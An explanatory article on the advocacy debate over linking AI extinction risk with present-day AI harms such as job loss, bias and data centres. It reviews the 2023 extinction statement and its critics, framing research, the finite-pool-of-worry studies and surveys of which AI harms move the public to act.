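# Linking AI extinction risk to present-day AI harms: does it widen or split support for restraint?

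## What it means to link extinction risk to present harms

Some people fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will one day kill everyone or permanently end human control, a possibility called extinction risk or existential risk. Others object to present harms, meaning damage that AI is doing now or may do soon, such as lost jobs, harm to children, bias, fraud and the local effects of data centres. Either worry can lead a person to want restraint, which means any binding limit on building or deploying AI, from safety rules and liability to a pause or a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks).

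Campaigners for restraint disagree about linking, which means describing extinction risk and present harms together. Those in favour expect it to attract people who are not moved by talk of extinction alone. Those against expect it to cause quarrels, blur the message, or lead to laws that address present harms without reducing the larger risk of extinction.

### The dispute of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay on the conflict that followed, reported that the letter drew over 30,000 signatories and deeply felt criticism from many people who worked on AI policy.

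A much shorter text appeared on 30 May. It was a single sentence, which asked the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The preamble, reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged a broad spectrum of urgent risks but explained that people found the most severe ones hard to talk about. The statement was therefore kept short and left out present harms. The press release, however, described action on harms "already being felt across the world" as crucial, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned malicious use and misinformation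 as immediate risks.

This did not satisfy the critics. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker argued that hypothetical dangers distract the public and regulators from exploited labour, stolen data and energy use. Vice quoted the computer scientist Deborah Raji asking why something should have to be called an existential risk in order to matter. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily M. Bender and Baker's colleague Alex Hanna listed harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software. They urged regulators not to fall for what they saw as a corporate manoeuvre.

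These replies contain several separate objections, and linking helps with only some of them. Four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gave the fullest version of the objection about attention in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that governments pass a certain number of laws a year, academics have limited time, and people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so making extinction a global priority must draw attention away from workers, privacy and biased decisions. They foresaw the reply that the signatories wanted action on both, and answered that attention is too scarce for everything to be a priority. Researchers have since tested this claim experimentally.

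Richards and colleagues also thought the two dangers call for different rules. Limits on the open release of models make sense if the aim is to stop an autonomous AI from spreading beyond human control. But the same limits could hinder transparency or protect monopolies, and different wording would not remove that conflict.

Critics also suspect the motives of some who warn of extinction. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) warned of "Prometheans" who want to profit from bringing people fire and also be trusted as the firefighters. A campaign that adds job losses to its leaflets does nothing to answer this suspicion, though one that names the companies as culprits might.

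Finally, the critics doubted the extinction risk itself. Bender and Hanna compared language models to Magic 8 Balls and denied that they could reason, a description that looks less accurate now. Lazar and colleagues expressed the doubt more carefully. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut their data centres at once, and that if they believed the danger depended on a further scientific advance, harms already here deserved priority. Yet the same essay came close to arguing for linking the two, since it called for institutions that would reduce existing risks and also better prepare society for new ones.

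The essay on binary thinking described the two sides as stereotypes, which it labelled Ethics and Alignment, and then challenged those stereotypes. It found one large substantive difference, which was how likely each side thinks AI is to escape human control. Disagreements about urgency, money and good faith mostly follow from that. Some on the Ethics side had lost jobs for raising concerns and had seen funding go elsewhere. Some on the Alignment side thought that fixing only algorithmic harms was pointless given the larger danger. But both sides doubted that technology companies would take ethics seriously, and both blamed competitive pressure and weak accountability. The essay also observed that, in 2023, the political left and right both included people who took uncontrollable AI seriously and people who did not.

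### Earlier proposals to bridge the camps

Academics tried to close this gap before most of the public had heard of it. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the two research communities needed each other. Decisions about today's systems shape the technology and institutions that later systems inherit, and thinking about those later systems helps people make good decisions today.

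In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate questions: whether the concern is about present or more advanced capabilities, whether the effects arrive soon or far in the future, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. A person who fears that today's surveillance tools could entrench a dictatorship for generations fits neither label, because the fear is about present capabilities and distant effects.

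The proposal that matters most for campaigners is in *Bridging the gap* (2021), where Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that researchers with near-term and long-term concerns could cooperate on selected AI policies while keeping their own reasons. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practice while disagreeing about the principle behind it. One of Sunstein's examples is the protection of endangered species, where people can back the same law because they feel a duty to nature, care about stable ecosystems, or hope for new medicines.

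This proposal is the least demanding of the three for participants, because nobody has to change their mind about extinction. But somebody has to find policies that both sides want. All three papers were written with researchers and policy specialists in mind. Research on framing is a better starting point for understanding how voters react when they hear both arguments in the same speech.

### Frames

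A frame is a way of presenting an issue. In the standard definition, from the political scientist Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), a writer frames an issue by picking out certain parts of it and making those parts easier for readers to notice, understand or remember. The selection promotes a certain view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and what to do. During the Cold War, for example, American news treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned their aggression and recommended support for the other side. A text can frame an issue without covering all four.

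Entman illustrated the power of selection with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Subjects chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody; 72 per cent chose the certain option. The other version described the same programmes by the number of deaths, so the certain option was that 400 people would die, and only 22 per cent chose it. Leaving a consideration out of a frame can matter as much as including one, because most people do not supply the missing considerations themselves.

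On this scheme, the extinction statement is half a frame because it defines a problem and conveys its gravity by comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, but names no culprit and no specific remedy. That probably helps explain why the heads of three leading AI companies could sign it. Baker, Bender and Hanna offered a fuller frame, with the companies as the cause. Anyone who links the two frames has to decide whose account of the cause to keep.

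Sociologists of protest divide framing into three tasks, which Benford and Snow (2000) review in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*. Diagnosis identifies what is wrong and who is to blame, prognosis proposes a remedy, and motivation gives people a reason to act. People who agree on the problem may still disagree about its cause. Benford found that peace groups in the 1980s disagreed over whether the nuclear threat came chiefly from runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, moral decline or the superpowers themselves. The diagnosis also tends to limit which remedies seem reasonable. A group that blames reckless companies will lean towards liability and oversight, while one that thinks nobody can control a superintelligence will lean towards a ban.

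Benford's study of the same movement found that the more activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, the less they felt able to do anything about it. They got around this by appealing to duty. The finding concerns committed activists, so it may not apply to the general public, but it gives campaigners who warn of extinction one reason to include a nearer and more tractable harm in their message.

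Benford and Snow also expect a frame to persuade more people when it matches their everyday experience and they can point to evidence for it in the world. Present harms fit both conditions well. Benford and Snow cite Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied West German protest campaigns of the late 1980s and hypothesised that a frame covering more problems can address more social groups and so mobilise more people. Gerhards and Rucht added that the audience must find the connection between the problems plausible. Much of the argument over linking depends on whether a laid-off illustrator, or the parent of a child harmed by a chatbot, sees any connection between that harm and human extinction.

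Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues (1986) identified four ways that movements link their concerns to other people's, and called them frame alignment. They considered some form of alignment necessary for taking part in a movement.

- **Frame bridging** joins two compatible frames that had no connection before. A group worried about extinction and a group worried about children's use of chatbots campaign together for the same testing law, each for its own reasons.
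- **Frame amplification** sharpens a value or belief that the audience already holds, as when a campaigner appeals to the familiar feeling that companies should not experiment on the public without consent.
- **Frame extension** widens a movement's own frame to take in concerns that matter to potential recruits. Here the extinction group adopts children's safety as one of its causes.
- **Frame transformation** replaces an old understanding with a new one, for instance by persuading people who regard AI as a consumer product to regard it as a weapon.

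Linking usually means bridging or extension. In the studies that Benford and Snow reviewed, extension set off disputes within movements about ideological purity, efficiency and turf. Members can also extend a frame themselves, as they did in the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886, which became unstable when its leaders disliked the result. These historical case studies show that extension can cause conflict, but they provide little evidence of how often it does. Bridging carries less of this risk because each group keeps its own frame, though the groups still have to tolerate one another.

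### Where linking happens

Campaigners can link extinction risk to present harms in a message, a demand, a coalition or an organisation's agenda, though they often argue about linking as if it were a single choice. A message, such as a speech or advertisement, links the two dangers if it mentions both. A demand links them if one policy would address both. A coalition does so if separate organisations with different worries work together, and an organisation's agenda does so if the same staff campaign on both. A group can do one of these without the others. For example, it might speak only about extinction in public while lobbying for a bill alongside a trade union that never mentions extinction.

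Coalitions and wider agendas also draw different objections. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Minh Nguyen, a climate activist turned AI safety worker, feared that people with a poor grasp of the problem would overwhelm a broad coalition, and gave data centres' water use as a point on which the two sides cannot agree. The usual objection to a wider agenda is mission dilution, in which a movement loses focus on its original aim as it takes on others.

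At the level of demands, it matters a great deal whether people share one demand or must accept several. A shared demand is a single policy that people back for different reasons. Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of human-level AI, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. A member who fears for her job and one who fears extinction therefore back the same pause. A package is a set of demands that supporters must accept together. For example, a bill might combine a pause on training the largest models with a tax on automation and a limit on the water that data centres may use. Someone who wants the pause but dislikes the tax has a reason not to support the bill, so each extra demand can drive away some supporters as well as attract others.

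Shared demands and packages are easy to confuse because both produce a leaflet that lists many grievances. Stix and Maas argue for shared demands, and their proposal offers no support for packages.

### What counts as success

Campaigners on both sides tend to cite whichever result suits them, either a large poll majority or a core of devoted supporters. Five outcomes matter, and linking could improve one while damaging another.

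The simplest measure of support is how many people favor restraint. A second is how strongly they favor it, including whether they would write to a legislator or change their vote, and how high they rank AI among the issues they care about. Pollsters call that ranking salience, a narrower use of the word than Entman's. Linking extinction risk to a present harm might add many supporters who agree when asked but never think about it again.

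The third outcome is how long the support lasts. A person who joined because of a local data centre may leave once the developer cancels it, and one who joined out of fear of imminent catastrophe may leave if several years pass without one. The fourth is which parties the supporters belong to. Some present harms are already partisan issues, and a campaign that adopts them could gain millions of people from one party but lose the other party's support, and with it any chance of passing a law that needs votes from both.

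The last question is whether the policy that campaigners win addresses extinction risk at all. A law that ends today's damage is a complete success for someone concerned only with that damage, but for someone worried about extinction it may be a partial win that leaves the larger danger in place and removes the pressure for anything more. For example, a strict ban on companion chatbots for children could pass with huge, lasting support from both parties and have no effect on whether a company builds a superintelligence.

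## Whether extinction warnings draw concern away from present harms

Like Richards and colleagues, the editors of *Nature* feared that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay answering the editors, quotes their advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If they are right, a campaigner who adds extinction to a speech about job losses makes the audience care less about jobs, and groups fighting present harms have a good reason to avoid campaigns that warn of extinction.

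Extinction warnings draw concern away from present harms only if they use up something limited, and only if some of it would otherwise have gone to present harms. Someone who spends ten minutes reading about rogue AI might otherwise have read about football, in which case present harms lost no attention. The answer may be quite different for a person's capacity for worry, a newspaper's space, a foundation's budget and a parliament's calendar.

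### The finite pool of worry

The claim has a basis in a psychological hypothesis, the finite pool of worry, that people who grow more worried about one danger become less worried about others. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, credited the observation to Linville and Fischer (1991). She cautioned climate scientists that frightening people about global warming might make them less concerned about other risks.

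Her main evidence was an experiment that she and two colleagues ran with Argentine farmers. The farmers planned their crops in two scenarios and rated their worry about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices, each from 0 to 10. The second scenario added a forecast of bad weather for the season. Worry about the climate rose, but worry about politics fell, although the political risk was the same. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of about −0.5.

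The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much larger test, because it suddenly added a frightening new danger to the existing ones. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55 per cent still thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, while 33 per cent thought the opposite.

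Online discussion of climate change did fall early in the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent in its first six months. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) measured an 80 per cent fall in the sharing of climate content on Facebook in the United States in spring 2020.

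Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as worry about COVID-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They concluded that attention to threats may well be finite, but there is little evidence that worry is. Weber was one of the researchers, so this conclusion partly corrects her own earlier view.

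*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier presentation of the same project, reported that as COVID-19 took up more of Twitter and the news, climate change and terrorism took up less, while the economy and unemployment took up more. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so people discussed it and unemployment together. Extinction risk and job losses from AI also share a cause, so they might well rise together in public discussion. That is an analogy, though, and nobody in the study was asked about AI.

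*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence mixed and cites work in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change may now be a permanent part of people's pool of worry, after a decade in which people got used to it. Worries about AI are newer and could be easier to displace.

### The experiments with AI headlines

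Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim directly for AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

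Each study assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

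Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Study 1 asked about "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up two things, so Study 2 asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 used all three measures. These are the estimated effects of reading the extinction headlines:

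| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
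| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. With 69 hypotheses across the three studies, a few would meet that threshold by luck, so the adjusted figure is the better one to use.

The extinction headlines raised the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are also positive. The exception is the rating of impact in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 and only just missed significance. Biased hiring software may seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction, but the same rating rose slightly in the larger Study 3, so the drop may have been chance. The published figures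 for Study 3 imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, which rules out a fall as big as the one in Study 2, but not a very small one.

People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In a University of Zurich press statement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that people were "much more worried" about present risks. That goes a little beyond these ratings, because people can worry most about an outcome they think is unlikely.

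The experiments leave several questions unanswered for campaigners. They measured responses to one set of headlines in one sitting, and a year of such headlines might have a different effect. Hoes and Gilardi report only the effects of extinction headlines, so their results don't show whether hearing about deepfakes and job losses makes people more or less concerned about extinction, which campaigners worried mainly about extinction would need to know. No group read about both dangers together, so the experiments didn't test the effect of linking them.

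### Why the worries might go together

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is worried about extinction, thought the result was unsurprising. People who learn of a new danger from a technology don't usually conclude that its other dangers are smaller, and may well trust the technology less overall. He read the experiments as showing that extinction warnings also raise concern about immediate harms. The table gives that only weak support, because the increase remains after the adjustment only in Study 1.

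Mowshowitz allowed for exceptions. Someone with a fixed budget has to choose between the two concerns, and some remedies that work on today's systems would fail on more capable ones. An opponent who hears five arguments may also attack the weakest and ignore the rest. He thought most of the damage was to extinction warnings, because their association with AI ethics had made "safety" an unwelcome word to the Trump administration and many in Congress.

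At least one critic, Arvind Narayanan, has dropped the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In 2023 he joined Lazar and Howard in arguing for putting present harms first, but when the paper came out he said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the warnings' effect on individual opinion, which the experiments address, from their effect on the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He thought the feared harm to coalitions had not happened either, since the two camps had often benefited from each other's work without cooperating.

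### News coverage and grants

Extinction doesn't seem to take up a large part of what journalists write about AI's dangers, as it should if it had crowded other harms out of the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify 47,731 negative effects of AI in English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks were the fifth most common of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers and found a growing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, the same period in which talk of extinction became common.

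Some coverage is hard to classify as being about either extinction or present harms. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that language about danger rose from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent of the frames in its sample after ChatGPT's release, and that journalists more often mentioned "AI risks" without saying which.

At the end of 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, made the broadest attempt to check whether extinction warnings draw attention and money away from present harms. After extinction risk became news that spring, people searched Google more for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright, but less for autonomous weapons. He then tried to control for general excitement about AI. For most topics, he could not distinguish the effect of interest in extinction from zero. Copyright seemed to lose a little, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns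 against biased AI, seemed to gain about as much.

Funding did not stop either. The Ford Foundation awarded the League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

All this is weak evidence, as Grunewald himself said. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so grants made in August 2023 may reflect priorities from before the extinction statement. A larger problem is that interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT, so work on bias could have gained money and readers while getting less than it would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. The figures make a collapse very unlikely, but they can't rule out that kind of loss.

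### Legislators' time

The distraction claim is most plausible for legislatures, because a committee that spends a month on one bill cannot spend that month on another, however concerned its members are about both. The pandemic studies also suggest this, since it was attention that ran short during the pandemic.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) formally set out the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms. One of its premises is that these warnings lead politicians to concentrate on future AI, but they found little sign of this. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing in part that smaller,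 specialised systems might be just as dangerous. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he is hardly neutral, but anyone can check the examples.

This evidence has limits. A governor acts at the end of the legislative process, and by then the vetoed bill had already taken up months of lawmakers' and lobbyists' time. Nobody can tell from the bills that passed which others might have taken its place.

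The critics' best example is probably Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to extinction and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues compare the summit to a climate summit, which nobody expects to spend its time on local air pollution. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

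A proper test would track hearings, staff and bills over several years, and compare places where extinction risk became a political issue with places where it did not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions, and Hoes and Gilardi's work as evidence only about individuals.

Weber also found that people who worry about a danger tend to take one step against it and then stop, even where several would help, presumably because the first relieves the worry. She called this the single action bias. In the early 1990s, farmers concerned about global warming changed how they farmed, changed how they priced their crops, or lobbied the government, but they hardly ever did more than one of these. Her evidence is about individuals, and legislatures may behave differently. If they don't,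 passing one AI law could make legislators much less willing to pass a second, whichever danger the first addressed. That would worsen the competition between two camps with separate bills, which they could avoid by uniting behind a shared demand that needed only one law.

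## Which AI harms move people to act

Hoes and Gilardi measured what people believed about AI's dangers, but a campaign for restraint also needs some of its audience to sign petitions, write to legislators or change their vote. Two later studies, one American and one British, compared how much different AI harms make people want to act, and extinction came last in both.

### An American test of eighteen messages

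Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) note in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that most people favour strong rules on AI but rank it low among the problems they care about, and that lobbyists and political elites mostly decide such issues. To find out what might rouse the public, they surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

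The survey used best-worst scaling, also known as maximum difference scaling, which works like this:

1. A participant sees four of the eighteen messages, drawn at random, and picks the most compelling and the least compelling.
2. The participant repeats this with new draws, fifteen times in all. That makes 60 appearances per person, so each person sees each message about three times, and each message appears about 3,500 times across the sample.
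3. The researchers score each message by how often people picked it as best and as worst. The simplest score is the number of best picks minus the number of worst picks, divided by the number of appearances. A message with 3,500 appearances, 1,400 best picks and 350 worst picks would score (1,400 − 350) / 3,500 = 0.3.
4. The average of a theme's three messages gives the score for the theme.

The forced choice makes messages easier to compare than separate ratings do, because people tend to rate everything highly and some rate more generously than others.

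Jobs scored highest, followed by children. The three messages about children got very similar scores, so their exact wording seems to have mattered little. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Participants more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, with existential risk at the bottom. The paper's abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics", which is a slight exaggeration, since it came last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

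The survey ranks the messages but doesn't measure their effect. Each question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the simple scores add up to zero across the whole set. Some messages would score below zero even if all eighteen led people to contact their representatives, and some would score above zero even if none did. The survey shows that Americans found the extinction messages less compelling than the ones about jobs. It doesn't establish the paper's stronger conclusion, that abstract risks "fail to mobilize" the public, because it had no control group that read nothing and only asked people to choose between messages.

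Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which was about zero without it. One poorly chosen message could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few.

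Jobs, the top-ranked theme, may also fail to move people to political action. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who finds a message about jobs compelling may therefore respond by retraining.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI, and a third author works for the campaign agency Blue State. They have a professional interest in showing that better messages would mobilise people. But they also believe AI could cause extinction and write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to come last.

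### Three psychological barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction does so badly at moving people to act. They admit that they inferred all three from research on other subjects, and that nobody has shown by experiment that these explanations apply to AI.

The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people respond by defending their self-esteem and existing beliefs or by pushing the reminder away. On this view, a book title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts attention and then makes most people dismiss the message. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not dismiss the extinction headlines. Avoidance might still explain why people who accept the danger do nothing about it, though that is a narrower claim.

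The second is exponential growth bias. People underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it keeps doubling, and experiments have found this error even in highly educated people who know about the bias. Trippenbach and colleagues think it makes it hard to take seriously a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. The bias is well established, but it fits the results poorly. Someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve should also underestimate how many jobs it will take, yet job loss ranked first.

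The third explanation is the self-reference effect: people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but most adults have had a job and many have children. This explanation seems more plausible than the other two, but the effect comes from research on memory, and personal relevance may not be what matters. People without children ranked the messages about children second. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that seven in ten people worried about AI's economic effects, but concern about their own jobs was somewhat lower. People may respond more to harms they can easily picture happening to someone than to harms they expect to experience themselves.

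These explanations have difficulty accounting for reactions to nuclear war. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, affected public opinion even though it dealt with mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That answer supports the third explanation but weakens the first, because a film full of reminders of death should have made people turn away regardless of what they remembered.

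In the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder says the paper's third barrier is that people feel powerless because nobody would be left to rescue if everyone died. That idea isn't in the paper, but it resembles the helplessness that Benford found among peace activists.

Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They compared Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little from a very low level after the extinction statement of May 2023, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025. They rose then, when the news covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. One identifiable person's death seems to have raised interest in regulation more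 than a warning about human extinction did. However, the researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile, and a burst of searches is far short of a movement.

### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, planned an experiment to measure how reading about different AI harms affects people's willingness to act. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support projects, it said it would randomly split participants into groups, have each group read about a different harm, and record both what people intend to do and what they actually do, such as signing a petition. Because the groups are random, any difference in willingness to act between them should come from the reading.

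The forum post is the source for the results, which it dates to March 2026. The Lab ran a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults and gave each harm a score on an index of willingness to act:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Relationship harms | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The post doesn't explain how the Lab calculated the index, so the order of the harms is more informative than the gaps between their scores. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the Lab set the best performer at 100 and scored the others relative to it. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act, and the raw differences could be large or small.

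More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, although signing at the end of a survey takes very little effort. The figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than people who read about the environment.

According to the post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms happening now and on harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. The Lab's plan implies that it assigned people to harms, not to emotions. If so, the anger result is a correlation, and people already inclined to protest may get angry more easily.

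Another account of the same research seems to contradict the index of action, which environmental harms topped. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reported that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern, and inferred that it was the harm most likely to provoke protest. Both findings can be true if people are not most willing to act on the harm that worries them most, but then the inference doesn't hold. Polls that measure only concern would then be a poor guide for a campaign that wants people to act.

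Social Change Lab's founder worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and the lab's donors include the Climate Emergency Fund, so the environment's first-place ranking fits the lab's sympathies. The lab registered its plan in advance, which limits how much those sympathies could have influenced the analysis.

The post finds the same pattern outside the survey. In February 2026, about 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest so far, in London. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania, and the project was dropped. But marching takes much more effort than signing, and the townspeople had a specific project to stop and a realistic hope of stopping it, while no town council can block superintelligence. The difference in numbers may depend as much on the chance of winning as on how people feel about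 the harm.

### How far the two tests agree

The American and British studies had similar results on extinction but on little else. Jobs came first in the American study, which did not test an environmental theme. In the British study, the environment came first and jobs were well behind. The British trial covered harms to relationships but, according to the post, not children's use of AI companions. The studies differed in both country and method. Participants in one chose among four short messages, while those in the other read about one harm and then decided whether to act.

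News can also change the order. During the British trial, participants' written answers showed a surge of anger about child safety in the week when the scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, peaked. Grok had produced sexualised fake images of people, including children. Campaigners who pick a theme from either ranking would need to check it again within months.

Neither study tested linking extinction risk to present-day harms. Each American message covered one theme, and the British plan assigned each group one harm. The results are a reason to open a speech with jobs, children or a local data centre, but they don't show whether mentioning extinction afterwards would strengthen or weaken that argument.

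### An hour of argument

A short message may also be a poor test of the argument about extinction risk, because that argument takes several steps. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives some idea of the effect of longer exposure. It reports a survey at Harvard University of people who came to a book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised questions and counterarguments with him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

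Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose further, from 50 to 70 per cent, but it exaggerates the change because people answered in bands up to 20 points wide. The effect depended on how much they already knew:

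| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The total includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. Only two experts changed their answers, so the apparent fall in that group may be due to chance.

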